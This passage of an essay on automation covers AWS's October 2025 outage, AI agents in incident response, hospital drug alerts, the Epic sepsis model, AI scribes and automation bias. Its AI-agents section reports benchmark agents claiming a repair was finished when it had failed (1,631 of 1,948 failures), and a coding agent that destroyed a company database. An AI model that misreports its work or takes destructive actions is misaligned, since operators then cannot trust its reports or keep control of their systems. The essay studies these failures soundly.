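These tools work well for much the same reason compilers do. Their goals are precise and they can measure the results. Horn had hoped for more, including systems that could be told in ordinary English to watch a firm's competitors and adjust prices if the competitors were winning. A scheduler can keep five copies of a program running, but it can't check whether the program charges customers the right price.

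The remaining work moved to people who build and supervise the automation, whom Google calls site reliability engineers. They write the programs that install and repair other programs, choose what should set off an alarm, take turns being on call, and investigate failures. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) limits manual operations to 50 percent of their time, so that they can spend the rest removing the need for it. The need for such a limit shows that manual work remained. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 300,000 network and computer systems administrators, roughly as many as in 2008, although they and the new engineers were running far more computing. Each unit of computing therefore needed far less human work, but it is much harder to show that the total amount of human work fell.

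### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, suffered a failure in its northern Virginia data centres late on 19 October 2025 that disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to automation that managed records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into the numeric addresses that computers use.

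The records belonged to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which direct requests to a changing set of machines. If a person needed one minute per record, updating 200,000 records once would take over 3,300 hours, so people could not do this by hand at anything near the present scale.

AWS had divided the job between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner checked the machines' health and capacity and regularly wrote a new plan of addresses. Three independent DNS Enactors, in separate locations, each picked up the latest plan and applied it. AWS used three so that the system would keep working if one failed.

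Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in use. Normally it finished quickly and one check was enough. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, for reasons that AWS does not give. Calling the old plan 100 and the new one 140, the failure went like this:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, then gets delayed | |
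| Keeps retrying | Applies plan 140 everywhere |
| Applies plan 100 to DynamoDB's main regional address, replacing plan 140 | Starts deleting plans that are much older than 140 |
| | Deletes plan 100, which is now in use |

Deleting the plan removed every numeric address for DynamoDB's main regional name, so programs that looked up the name got an empty answer. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan. The database's machines were healthy, but programs trying to open new connections could not find them.

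The slow Enactor was retrying as its designers intended, and the fast one was cleaning up old plans, so no single program had broken down. Rechecking a plan's age as part of every update would have prevented the accident, but the fault had gone unnoticed because it required an unlikely coincidence of timing. Digital had the same difficulty with XCON, whose testers went through 50 orders and could not see the rare ones.

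Engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records within 50 minutes. They used temporary measures to reconnect some internal services and to repair tools needed for the recovery. They had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

The repair then exposed a second failure. AWS rents out virtual computers on physical servers, and a management program must hold a current "lease" on each server before it can start new virtual computers there. These leases had been expiring while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew a huge number of them at once and could not finish before its attempts timed out. If an attempt expires after five minutes but the queue is ten minutes long, for example, each attempt has expired by the time the program reaches it, and a new one has joined the back of the queue. The program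 stays busy but makes no progress, even though the original cause is gone.

AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers carefully tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming requests and restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. Another program then worked through a backlog of network settings until 10:36 a.m.

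Some of the self-healing made matters worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, have a program that tests each machine and removes unhealthy ones. It was testing new machines before their network settings arrived, so it kept removing healthy machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the tests, which caused the system to withdraw capacity from whole locations. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic response and returned the healthy machines to service.

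Redshift, a data warehouse service, had a similar problem. Its automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but new machines could not start, so some customers' databases were stuck halfway through the replacement. Operators did not finish restoring them until the early hours of 21 October.

Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once, and to test how the lease program recovers.

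The outage shows that people need to be able to stop automation as well as start it. It is a poor argument for returning to manual control, which could not have kept DynamoDB running even on an ordinary day. AWS depended heavily on these programs, but its engineers could still find out what the programs had done and undo it. That skill is hard to maintain if the programs run for years without failing.

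### AI agents on call

Schedulers and scaling formulas handle failures that somebody anticipated. On-call engineers handle the rest by reading logs, forming theories and trying repairs. Companies are now giving some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which reused Kephart and Chess's title, asked whether language models could finally make IBM's idea a reality and proposed a hierarchy of such agents to run a demonstration web shop.

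The software developer Boris Tane proposed the boldest version, in which an agent would answer every alarm and wake a person only when it could not solve the problem. Tane started a company on this premise. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built and expects strange incidents if they take control of other systems. This is Horn's paradox again, but the argument does not show how often such incidents would happen or whether agents would prevent more incidents than they caused.

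Amazon has described a more cautious arrangement in the team behind Kiro, its AI programming tool. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling. In under 14 minutes, an agent wrote a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step, which the on-call engineer read before deciding what to do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls in this job only read data. This is the advising stage of IBM's path, reached about 25 years after the manifesto. The account comes from the vendor and features an incident that went well, but the agent plausibly spared the engineer a tedious search.

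Researchers have tested whether agents can do the repairs too. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) set up 90 problems in working applications and gave each agent 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7 percent of runs. Its score fell to 53.7 percent when the researchers added minor unrelated disturbances, such as a machine that briefly crashed and recovered. Agents tended to investigate the first anomaly they found.

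On 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had not included, the three stronger agents succeeded in only 15 to 28 percent of runs without disturbances. These figures are rough, since Claude Code did much better on the same problems when disturbances were added. Some of the problems were self-sustaining collapses like the one in AWS's lease program. In one, a brief overload made requests time out, and every program retried up to 30 times, which kept the system overloaded. The agents usually found the setting that caused the retries, but none identified both interacting causes.

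*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 repairs and used a stricter definition of success. The service had to stay healthy under traffic for three minutes after the agent finished, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The agent also had to leave forbidden settings and protected data alone. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 percent of the time.

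Finding the repair was often easier than completing it. Agents typically took 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, yet only 59 percent of those runs passed. Sometimes the agent stopped while a backlog was still clearing or left damaged records behind. In other runs it fixed the fault and then spoiled the repair, for example by raising a limit it had already set correctly. Letting the models reason for longer more than doubled the cost but raised the average success rate by less than five percentage points.

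These results bear on Tane's proposal because an agent can only call for help if it detects that it has failed. Across all ten models, 1,948 of the 3,000 runs failed, and in 1,631 of those the agent had reported the job finished. An ordinary alarm would catch many of these mistakes, since the service was still visibly unhealthy. It would not catch a repair that works only until the next restart, which was a problem in 782 of the failures.

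Agents have done worse on other tests. In May 2026 the best models scored below 50 percent at diagnosing incidents in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). *SRE-Marathon* (2026) ran systems continuously while faults overlapped, which is closer to real operations. Only one of the methods it tested handled any fault from start to finish, and that method handled at most two out of 59. The test used only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger models may do better. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems and the best automated system 17.9 percent.

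An agent that fails about a third of the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a month and each takes an engineer an hour, or 6,000 minutes in total. An agent attempts to repair all 100 and succeeds on 64. An engineer spends 10 minutes checking each attempt and an hour on each of the 36 that failed, which comes to 3,160 minutes, a saving of almost half. This assumes that the engineer catches every failure and that failed repairs do no further damage.

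It also assumes the number of incidents stays the same. At the same success rate, the saving would disappear at about 190 incidents a month, and AI may help produce the extra incidents. Clark and colleagues cite a report that AI-generated code contained 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code. They also cite a March 2026 Business Insider article whose headline said Amazon had tightened its controls on code after outages, "including one caused by AI".

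Public accounts of agents causing damage often lack technical detail. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that a coding agent had destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. This was a loss of data, not a failed attempt to repair an outage, and it has no public explanation comparable to AWS's hour-by-hour account of its October 2025 outage. But an on-call engineer could not have stepped in within nine seconds, so any protection would have had to be in place beforehand, such as limits on the agent's permissions or a backup it could not reach.

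## Medical records, alerts and AI note-taking

Hospitals also try to stop dangerous instructions before anyone carries them out, and their computers have checked doctors' prescriptions for decades. They have unusually good measurements of their tools' effects, because medical researchers often run controlled trials and electronic records log how long doctors spend on each task. Prescribing systems reduced errors but interrupted doctors with large numbers of warnings. Electronic records gave doctors hours of typing and messages, and AI "scribes" now do some of the typing.

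### How a computer checks a prescription

Hospitals use software called clinical decision support to check drug orders. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the patient could bleed. The software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney tests, and with a table of safe doses. It finds the two drugs in its list of interactions and shows the doctor a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning and give a reason, such as "will monitor".

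Electronic prescribing clearly reduced medication errors. Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that after a Boston hospital introduced it, serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55 percent, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries fell by only 17 percent, which could have been chance. The early system had few warnings, and much of the gain probably came from legible orders and menus of standard doses, which, unlike warnings, don't interrupt clinicians.

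### Why most warnings are wrong

Harmful orders are rare, so even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 orders would harm the patient, and the system flags 90 percent of the harmful orders (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90 percent of the safe ones (its specificity). It would flag 90 harmful orders and 990 safe ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
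|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or about 8 percent, are correct. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take four and a half hours, or three minutes per harmful order found, which is well worth the time. But a doctor who dismisses every warning unread will be right 92 percent of the time. If doctors come to read only one warning in ten, the system will prevent about nine errors instead of 90. This loss of attention after too many unhelpful warnings is called alert fatigue.

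Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would catch ten more harmful orders but leave all 990 false alarms. Raising the specificity to 99 percent would cut the false alarms to 99, and almost half of all warnings would then be correct.

Doctors do dismiss most warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of them. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. One study of outpatients between 2009 and 2011 had these results:

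| Subject of warning | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

The last column combines the other two. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. So a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the warnings or the doctors are at fault.

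Judgements of appropriateness are unreliable too. In one study of interaction warnings in intensive care, reviewers rated none of the overrides appropriate; in another, they rated 84 percent appropriate. Doctors probably do not differ that much, so the reviewers must have applied different standards. But all five studies in the review that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

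*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* offers some direct evidence of alert fatigue. Of the 584 prescribers who received warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 40 received almost half of the warnings and overrode about 90 percent of theirs. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer in three years overrode 70 percent on average. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the 40 had more patients who already tolerated the drugs.

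Another study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, found warnings on 10.5 percent of about 374,000 orders. Reviewers examined 382 of them and considered 7.3 percent clinically relevant. That is close to the 8 percent in the example above, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode.

Some of the reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings suggest that records were poorly maintained. They wrote that the medication list was out of date, or that the patient did not actually have the allergy listed in the record. Hospitals could prevent such warnings by correcting the records, but someone would have to spend time on it.

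Hospitals have also tried ranking warnings by severity. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that ranked its warnings with one that did not. Both used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most serious warnings, compared with 34 percent at the second, but the first hospital did not allow them to override those warnings. They also accepted 29 percent of the moderate warnings, which they could override, compared with 10 percent at the second hospital.

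Blocking a doctor's order can itself harm patients. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a near-total block on prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. Doctors who met the block gave up the combination 57 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent in the control group. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hospital should force doctors to obey a warning only if the warning is almost never wrong.

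### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, many without first testing it on their own patients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, yet it generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported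 0.76 to 0.83.

The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. The Michigan researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. A warning that comes when the doctor is already giving antibiotics may look accurate, but it gives the doctor no new information.

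About 12 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Even that overstates the alert's benefit, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The alert could have made the most difference for these patients.

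Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses a better definition of sepsis, and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version beat the first at all four, with areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original.

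The base rate of sepsis still limited how often the new version was right when it flagged a patient. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model had 96 percent specificity, and 20 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, its specificity was only 88 percent, but 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

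If staff responded to every high score, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the model saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using its original version in August 2025.

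Even so, sepsis alerts can work if somebody is ready to act on them. In a randomised trial (Tarabichi et al., 2022), an emergency department showed sepsis warnings to doctors and notified a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. Such a system requires a pharmacist's time, which may be one of the main reasons this one succeeded.

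### Hours in the record

Doctors also have to put information into the electronic record. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) measured the time this took at five American academic institutions. Clinicians who later adopted AI scribes had been spending about 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Documentation, mostly writing notes, took 2.7 of those hours. About 3.5 of the 7.4 hours fell outside scheduled time or on days without appointments. In primary care, the total was 8.7 hours.

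Electronic records also spare doctors some work, such as looking for missing charts and phoning for test results, and the record system does not log that saving. But they have made it easier for insurers, managers and patients to ask more of doctors.

For example, Holmgren and colleagues reported in 2022 that American doctors were receiving 57 percent more messages from patients than before the pandemic. Each extra message a day was associated with about 2.3 more minutes spent in the medical record. The messages can be worthwhile because they may save patients a trip to the clinic, but doctors' schedules often include no time to answer them.

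Hospitals then gave doctors AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with these drafts spent 22 percent longer reading messages, sent replies that were 18 percent longer, and saved no time writing. Garcia and colleagues also found no time savings at Stanford that year, but doctors there felt less burdened and less exhausted. The models behind these drafts are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how good a draft could be today. They do show that checking a draft can take as long as writing a short reply.

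### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69 percent in a simulation but did not significantly shorten visits. Time savings in real clinics have been much smaller.

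*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Doctors using a scribe called Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX cut theirs by 1.7 percent, which was not statistically significant. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX.

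These averages cover all visits, but doctors used the scribe in only about 30 percent of them. If the whole saving with Nabla came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds for each visit where they used it. An observational study of an emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found a similar saving of 73 seconds per patient.

Doctors used AI scribes more in a randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin, where the median clinician used one for 71 percent of notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the 66 clinicians saved about 20 minutes on notes per eight-hour day. They also seemed to work less after hours, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values.

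The larger, non-randomised study by Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the medical record overall. Their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. They may have spent some of the saved time checking drafts and answering messages. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only about a third of adopters used it that often.

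A comparison group is important because doctors without scribes sometimes speed up too. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while other doctors' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7. A before-and-after study of the users alone would have attributed the full 30-second reduction to the scribe, but their time fell by only 12 seconds more than other doctors' time did.

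Documentation also takes up only about a third of the time clinicians spend in the record. A scribe that wrote perfect notes instantly would still leave them with nearly five of the 7.4 hours, much as a faster way of writing code leaves programmers with design and testing.

AI scribes seem to reduce strain more than they save time. In Wisconsin, 56 percent of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe, compared with 35 percent with it. At UCLA, scores for burnout and task load improved with both scribes, including the one that saved almost no time, though larger studies need to confirm this, according to the trial's report. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-institution study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout seen in earlier research.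 Correcting a note may be less tiring than composing one while listening to a patient. Clinicians also knew whether they had a scribe, and their hopes for the new tool may have affected their survey answers.

UCLA doctors reported that AI scribes' notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) warns that such mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. A doctor may notice a symptom in the draft that the patient never mentioned, but omissions are harder to notice, especially at the end of a day with 20 patients.

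The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. This is an inexpensive way to look for a general decline in quality, but the grader may miss the same things as the scribe. The team also noted that the vendor could change the software without telling the hospital, so a scribe that performed well in a trial might behave differently a few months later. The team therefore checks the clinic's records for sudden changes every two weeks.

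### What patients, clinicians and insurers gained

The clearest benefit to patients has been safer prescribing. The evidence that AI scribes help them is weaker. The Wisconsin team invited 856 patients to discuss their visits and interviewed 20, who said clinicians were more attentive and notes were easier to read. Those who agreed may have been unusually happy with their care. Patients could also be harmed if a doctor signs a note that omits something important.

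Clinicians appear to save a little time overall. Going by the five-institution study, someone with 24 scheduled hours a week would spend about 40 fewer minutes in the record. Adopters also saw about half an extra patient a week. If a visit and its paperwork take 30 minutes, that takes up 15 of those 40 minutes. The saving is then only 25 minutes a week, which helps explain why doctors' evenings did not change much.

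AI scribes may save the hospital more labour than they save its doctors. At Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people paid to write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the AI scribe. The hospital might therefore find it hard to withdraw the tool, even though clinicians could still write their own notes.

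Insurers have so far paid more to doctors who use AI scribes. American insurers generally pay more for visits with more complicated problems, provided the note supports the higher charge. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who adopted scribes billed 5.8 percent more units of work per week while seeing 2.8 percent more patients, which implies almost 3 percent more billing per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of these claims. The extra revenue came to about $3,000 a year per doctor, compared with about $2,000 in the five-institution study. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained far more, $1,004 per clinician each month.

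Hospitals and insurers disagree about whether the higher bills are justified. If doctors used to leave problems out of their notes, they were undercharging, and fuller notes correct this. The Wisconsin trial gives this view some support, since billed diagnoses matched AI-assisted notes better than notes people wrote alone. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, suspects that hospitals are charging more for the same care. Its *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* points to hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose quickly without a matching rise in treatment. It estimates that aggressive AI-assisted coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending.

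That estimate comes from the insurers' side and covers billing software as well as scribes. DHInsights points out that the research does not establish that AI was the cause. A hospital that began recording mild cases of anaemia more carefully would show the same pattern. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated. But Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Trang (2026), a reporter for STAT News, that health plans, providers and investors at a private meeting all agreed that scribes were raising the complexity of bills.

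Scribes, then, probably add to insurers' burden overall. Insurers receive more expensive claims and must spend time deciding which ones to dispute. Hospitals must then answer those disputes, and the hospital association complains that appeals are already too burdensome. Both sides are using AI to cope. In prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment in advance, hospitals use AI to submit requests and insurers use it to assess them, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). Each request takes less work, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*, organisations are reporting more transactions and higher costs. Employers and patients, including patients whose doctors have never used a scribe, pay much of these costs through insurance premiums.

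## How people come to depend on tools they can no longer check

Clinicians who would hate to lose their AI scribe can still write their own notes. An office that can handle only 140 of its 700 weekly items by hand is in a different position, although people would say that both depend on their tools. The word covers at least four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
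| Dependence at scale | People cannot do the present amount of work without the tool | Divide the work they could do by hand by the work they do now (for the office, 140/700 = 20 percent) |
| Skill loss | People do the task less well by hand than they used to | Test the same people unaided before and after they use the tool, and compare them with people who never used it |
| Misplaced trust | People accept results that they have the evidence to reject | Plant errors in the tool's output and count how many its users catch |
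| Replacement cost | People keep an old tool because changing it is so expensive | Add up the money, staff time and disruption that a repair or replacement would take |

People can trust or need a tool and still be able to check it. In Ackoff's stock-control case, the managers trusted a faulty system although they knew the parts better than he did. Programmers could not work at their present scale without compilers, but they can test what a compiler produces. The danger comes when people need a tool and can no longer detect its errors.

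### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can leave people dependent on tools they can no longer check, even if everyone involved is competent. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and most of her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

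Taking over from a machine requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may overshoot too. Operators also forget how the plant works, because people remember best what they use often. And they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

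Operators who suddenly have to take over from a computer also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get this feel. Operators taking over from a computer have to act before they can get it.

Just watching is no easier, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

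Bainbridge's last difficulty applies even to an operator who never gets tired. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, the operator who has to check it faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot check each decision in time, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and they may lack the judgement even for that.

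She thought the first generation of automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. If so, a company could automate, see no problems for twenty years, and run into trouble only when those people retired.

### Practice, simulators and keeping people involved

One remedy Bainbridge proposed was for operators to control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was too risky, they could practise on a simulator, which could be quite crude if it only had to teach how the process behaved. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

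Operators need practice to keep their skills, but that practice looks more wasteful as the automation improves. Suppose a plant has 20 operators who each spend two hours a month on a simulator, or 480 hours a year together. If they have to intervene 100 times a year, that is about five hours of practice per intervention. If the automation improves and they intervene only five times a year, it is 96 hours, which a manager looking for savings will notice. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

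Designers can also make failures easier to see. An automatic controller can hide a leak by compensating for it until the leak becomes too large to offset, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought it should use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that was less efficient. She also thought a plant that could be shut down cheaply should shut down automatically, without requiring an operator to take over.

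Keeping people involved also has drawbacks. Bainbridge described one study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. This suggests that automation helps most when people are overloaded, which is also when they have the least time to check it.

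Her paper is mostly argument, with little data on how often skill loss caused accidents. But it has aged well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained.

### Missed events and wrong advice

Psychologists have tested misplaced trust directly, calling it automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

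Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
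| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. They still did better overall, because the aid prevented about 11 mistakes per student and caused about six. An employer would be right to install it unless the mistakes it caused were about twice as harmful as the ones it prevented. In an aircraft they might be, since the situations an aid handles badly are often unusual ones.

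The students underestimated the aid: it announced 94 percent of events, but on average they guessed 81 percent. Those who felt they could hand over responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have stopped looking at the gauges, rather than looking at them and believing the aid instead.

Skitka then tried to prevent the errors. In a second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, all with the aid. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. (The second person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so this was a test of a busy colleague.)

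Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions than students with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. A wrong instruction gives people something to check at a particular moment, whereas catching an event the aid has missed requires them to watch all the time, which Bainbridge thought people could not do.

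The participants were undergraduates with a few minutes' practice, and their aid was wrong far more often than a modern autopilot is. Professional pilots know more, but they also have less reason to expect a failure. Skitka reports that two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias in a related simulation, though no pilots flew alone for comparison.

### The endoscopists in Poland and Norway

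Skitka's experiments lasted about an hour, too short to show whether people lose a skill. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. As the doctor works, an AI system can mark possible adenomas (growths that may become cancer) on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that after the introduction they had the AI on some days but not others. The study looked only at procedures done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95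 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the AI caused this, doctors missed an adenoma in about one in 17 unassisted examinations that they would have found a few months earlier. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed.

Three months is also a very short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 procedures to forget the skill. The researchers suggested that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be closer to misplaced trust than to skill loss, and it might be easier to reverse.

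Norwegian researchers tested what happens after doctors stop using the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
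|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone.

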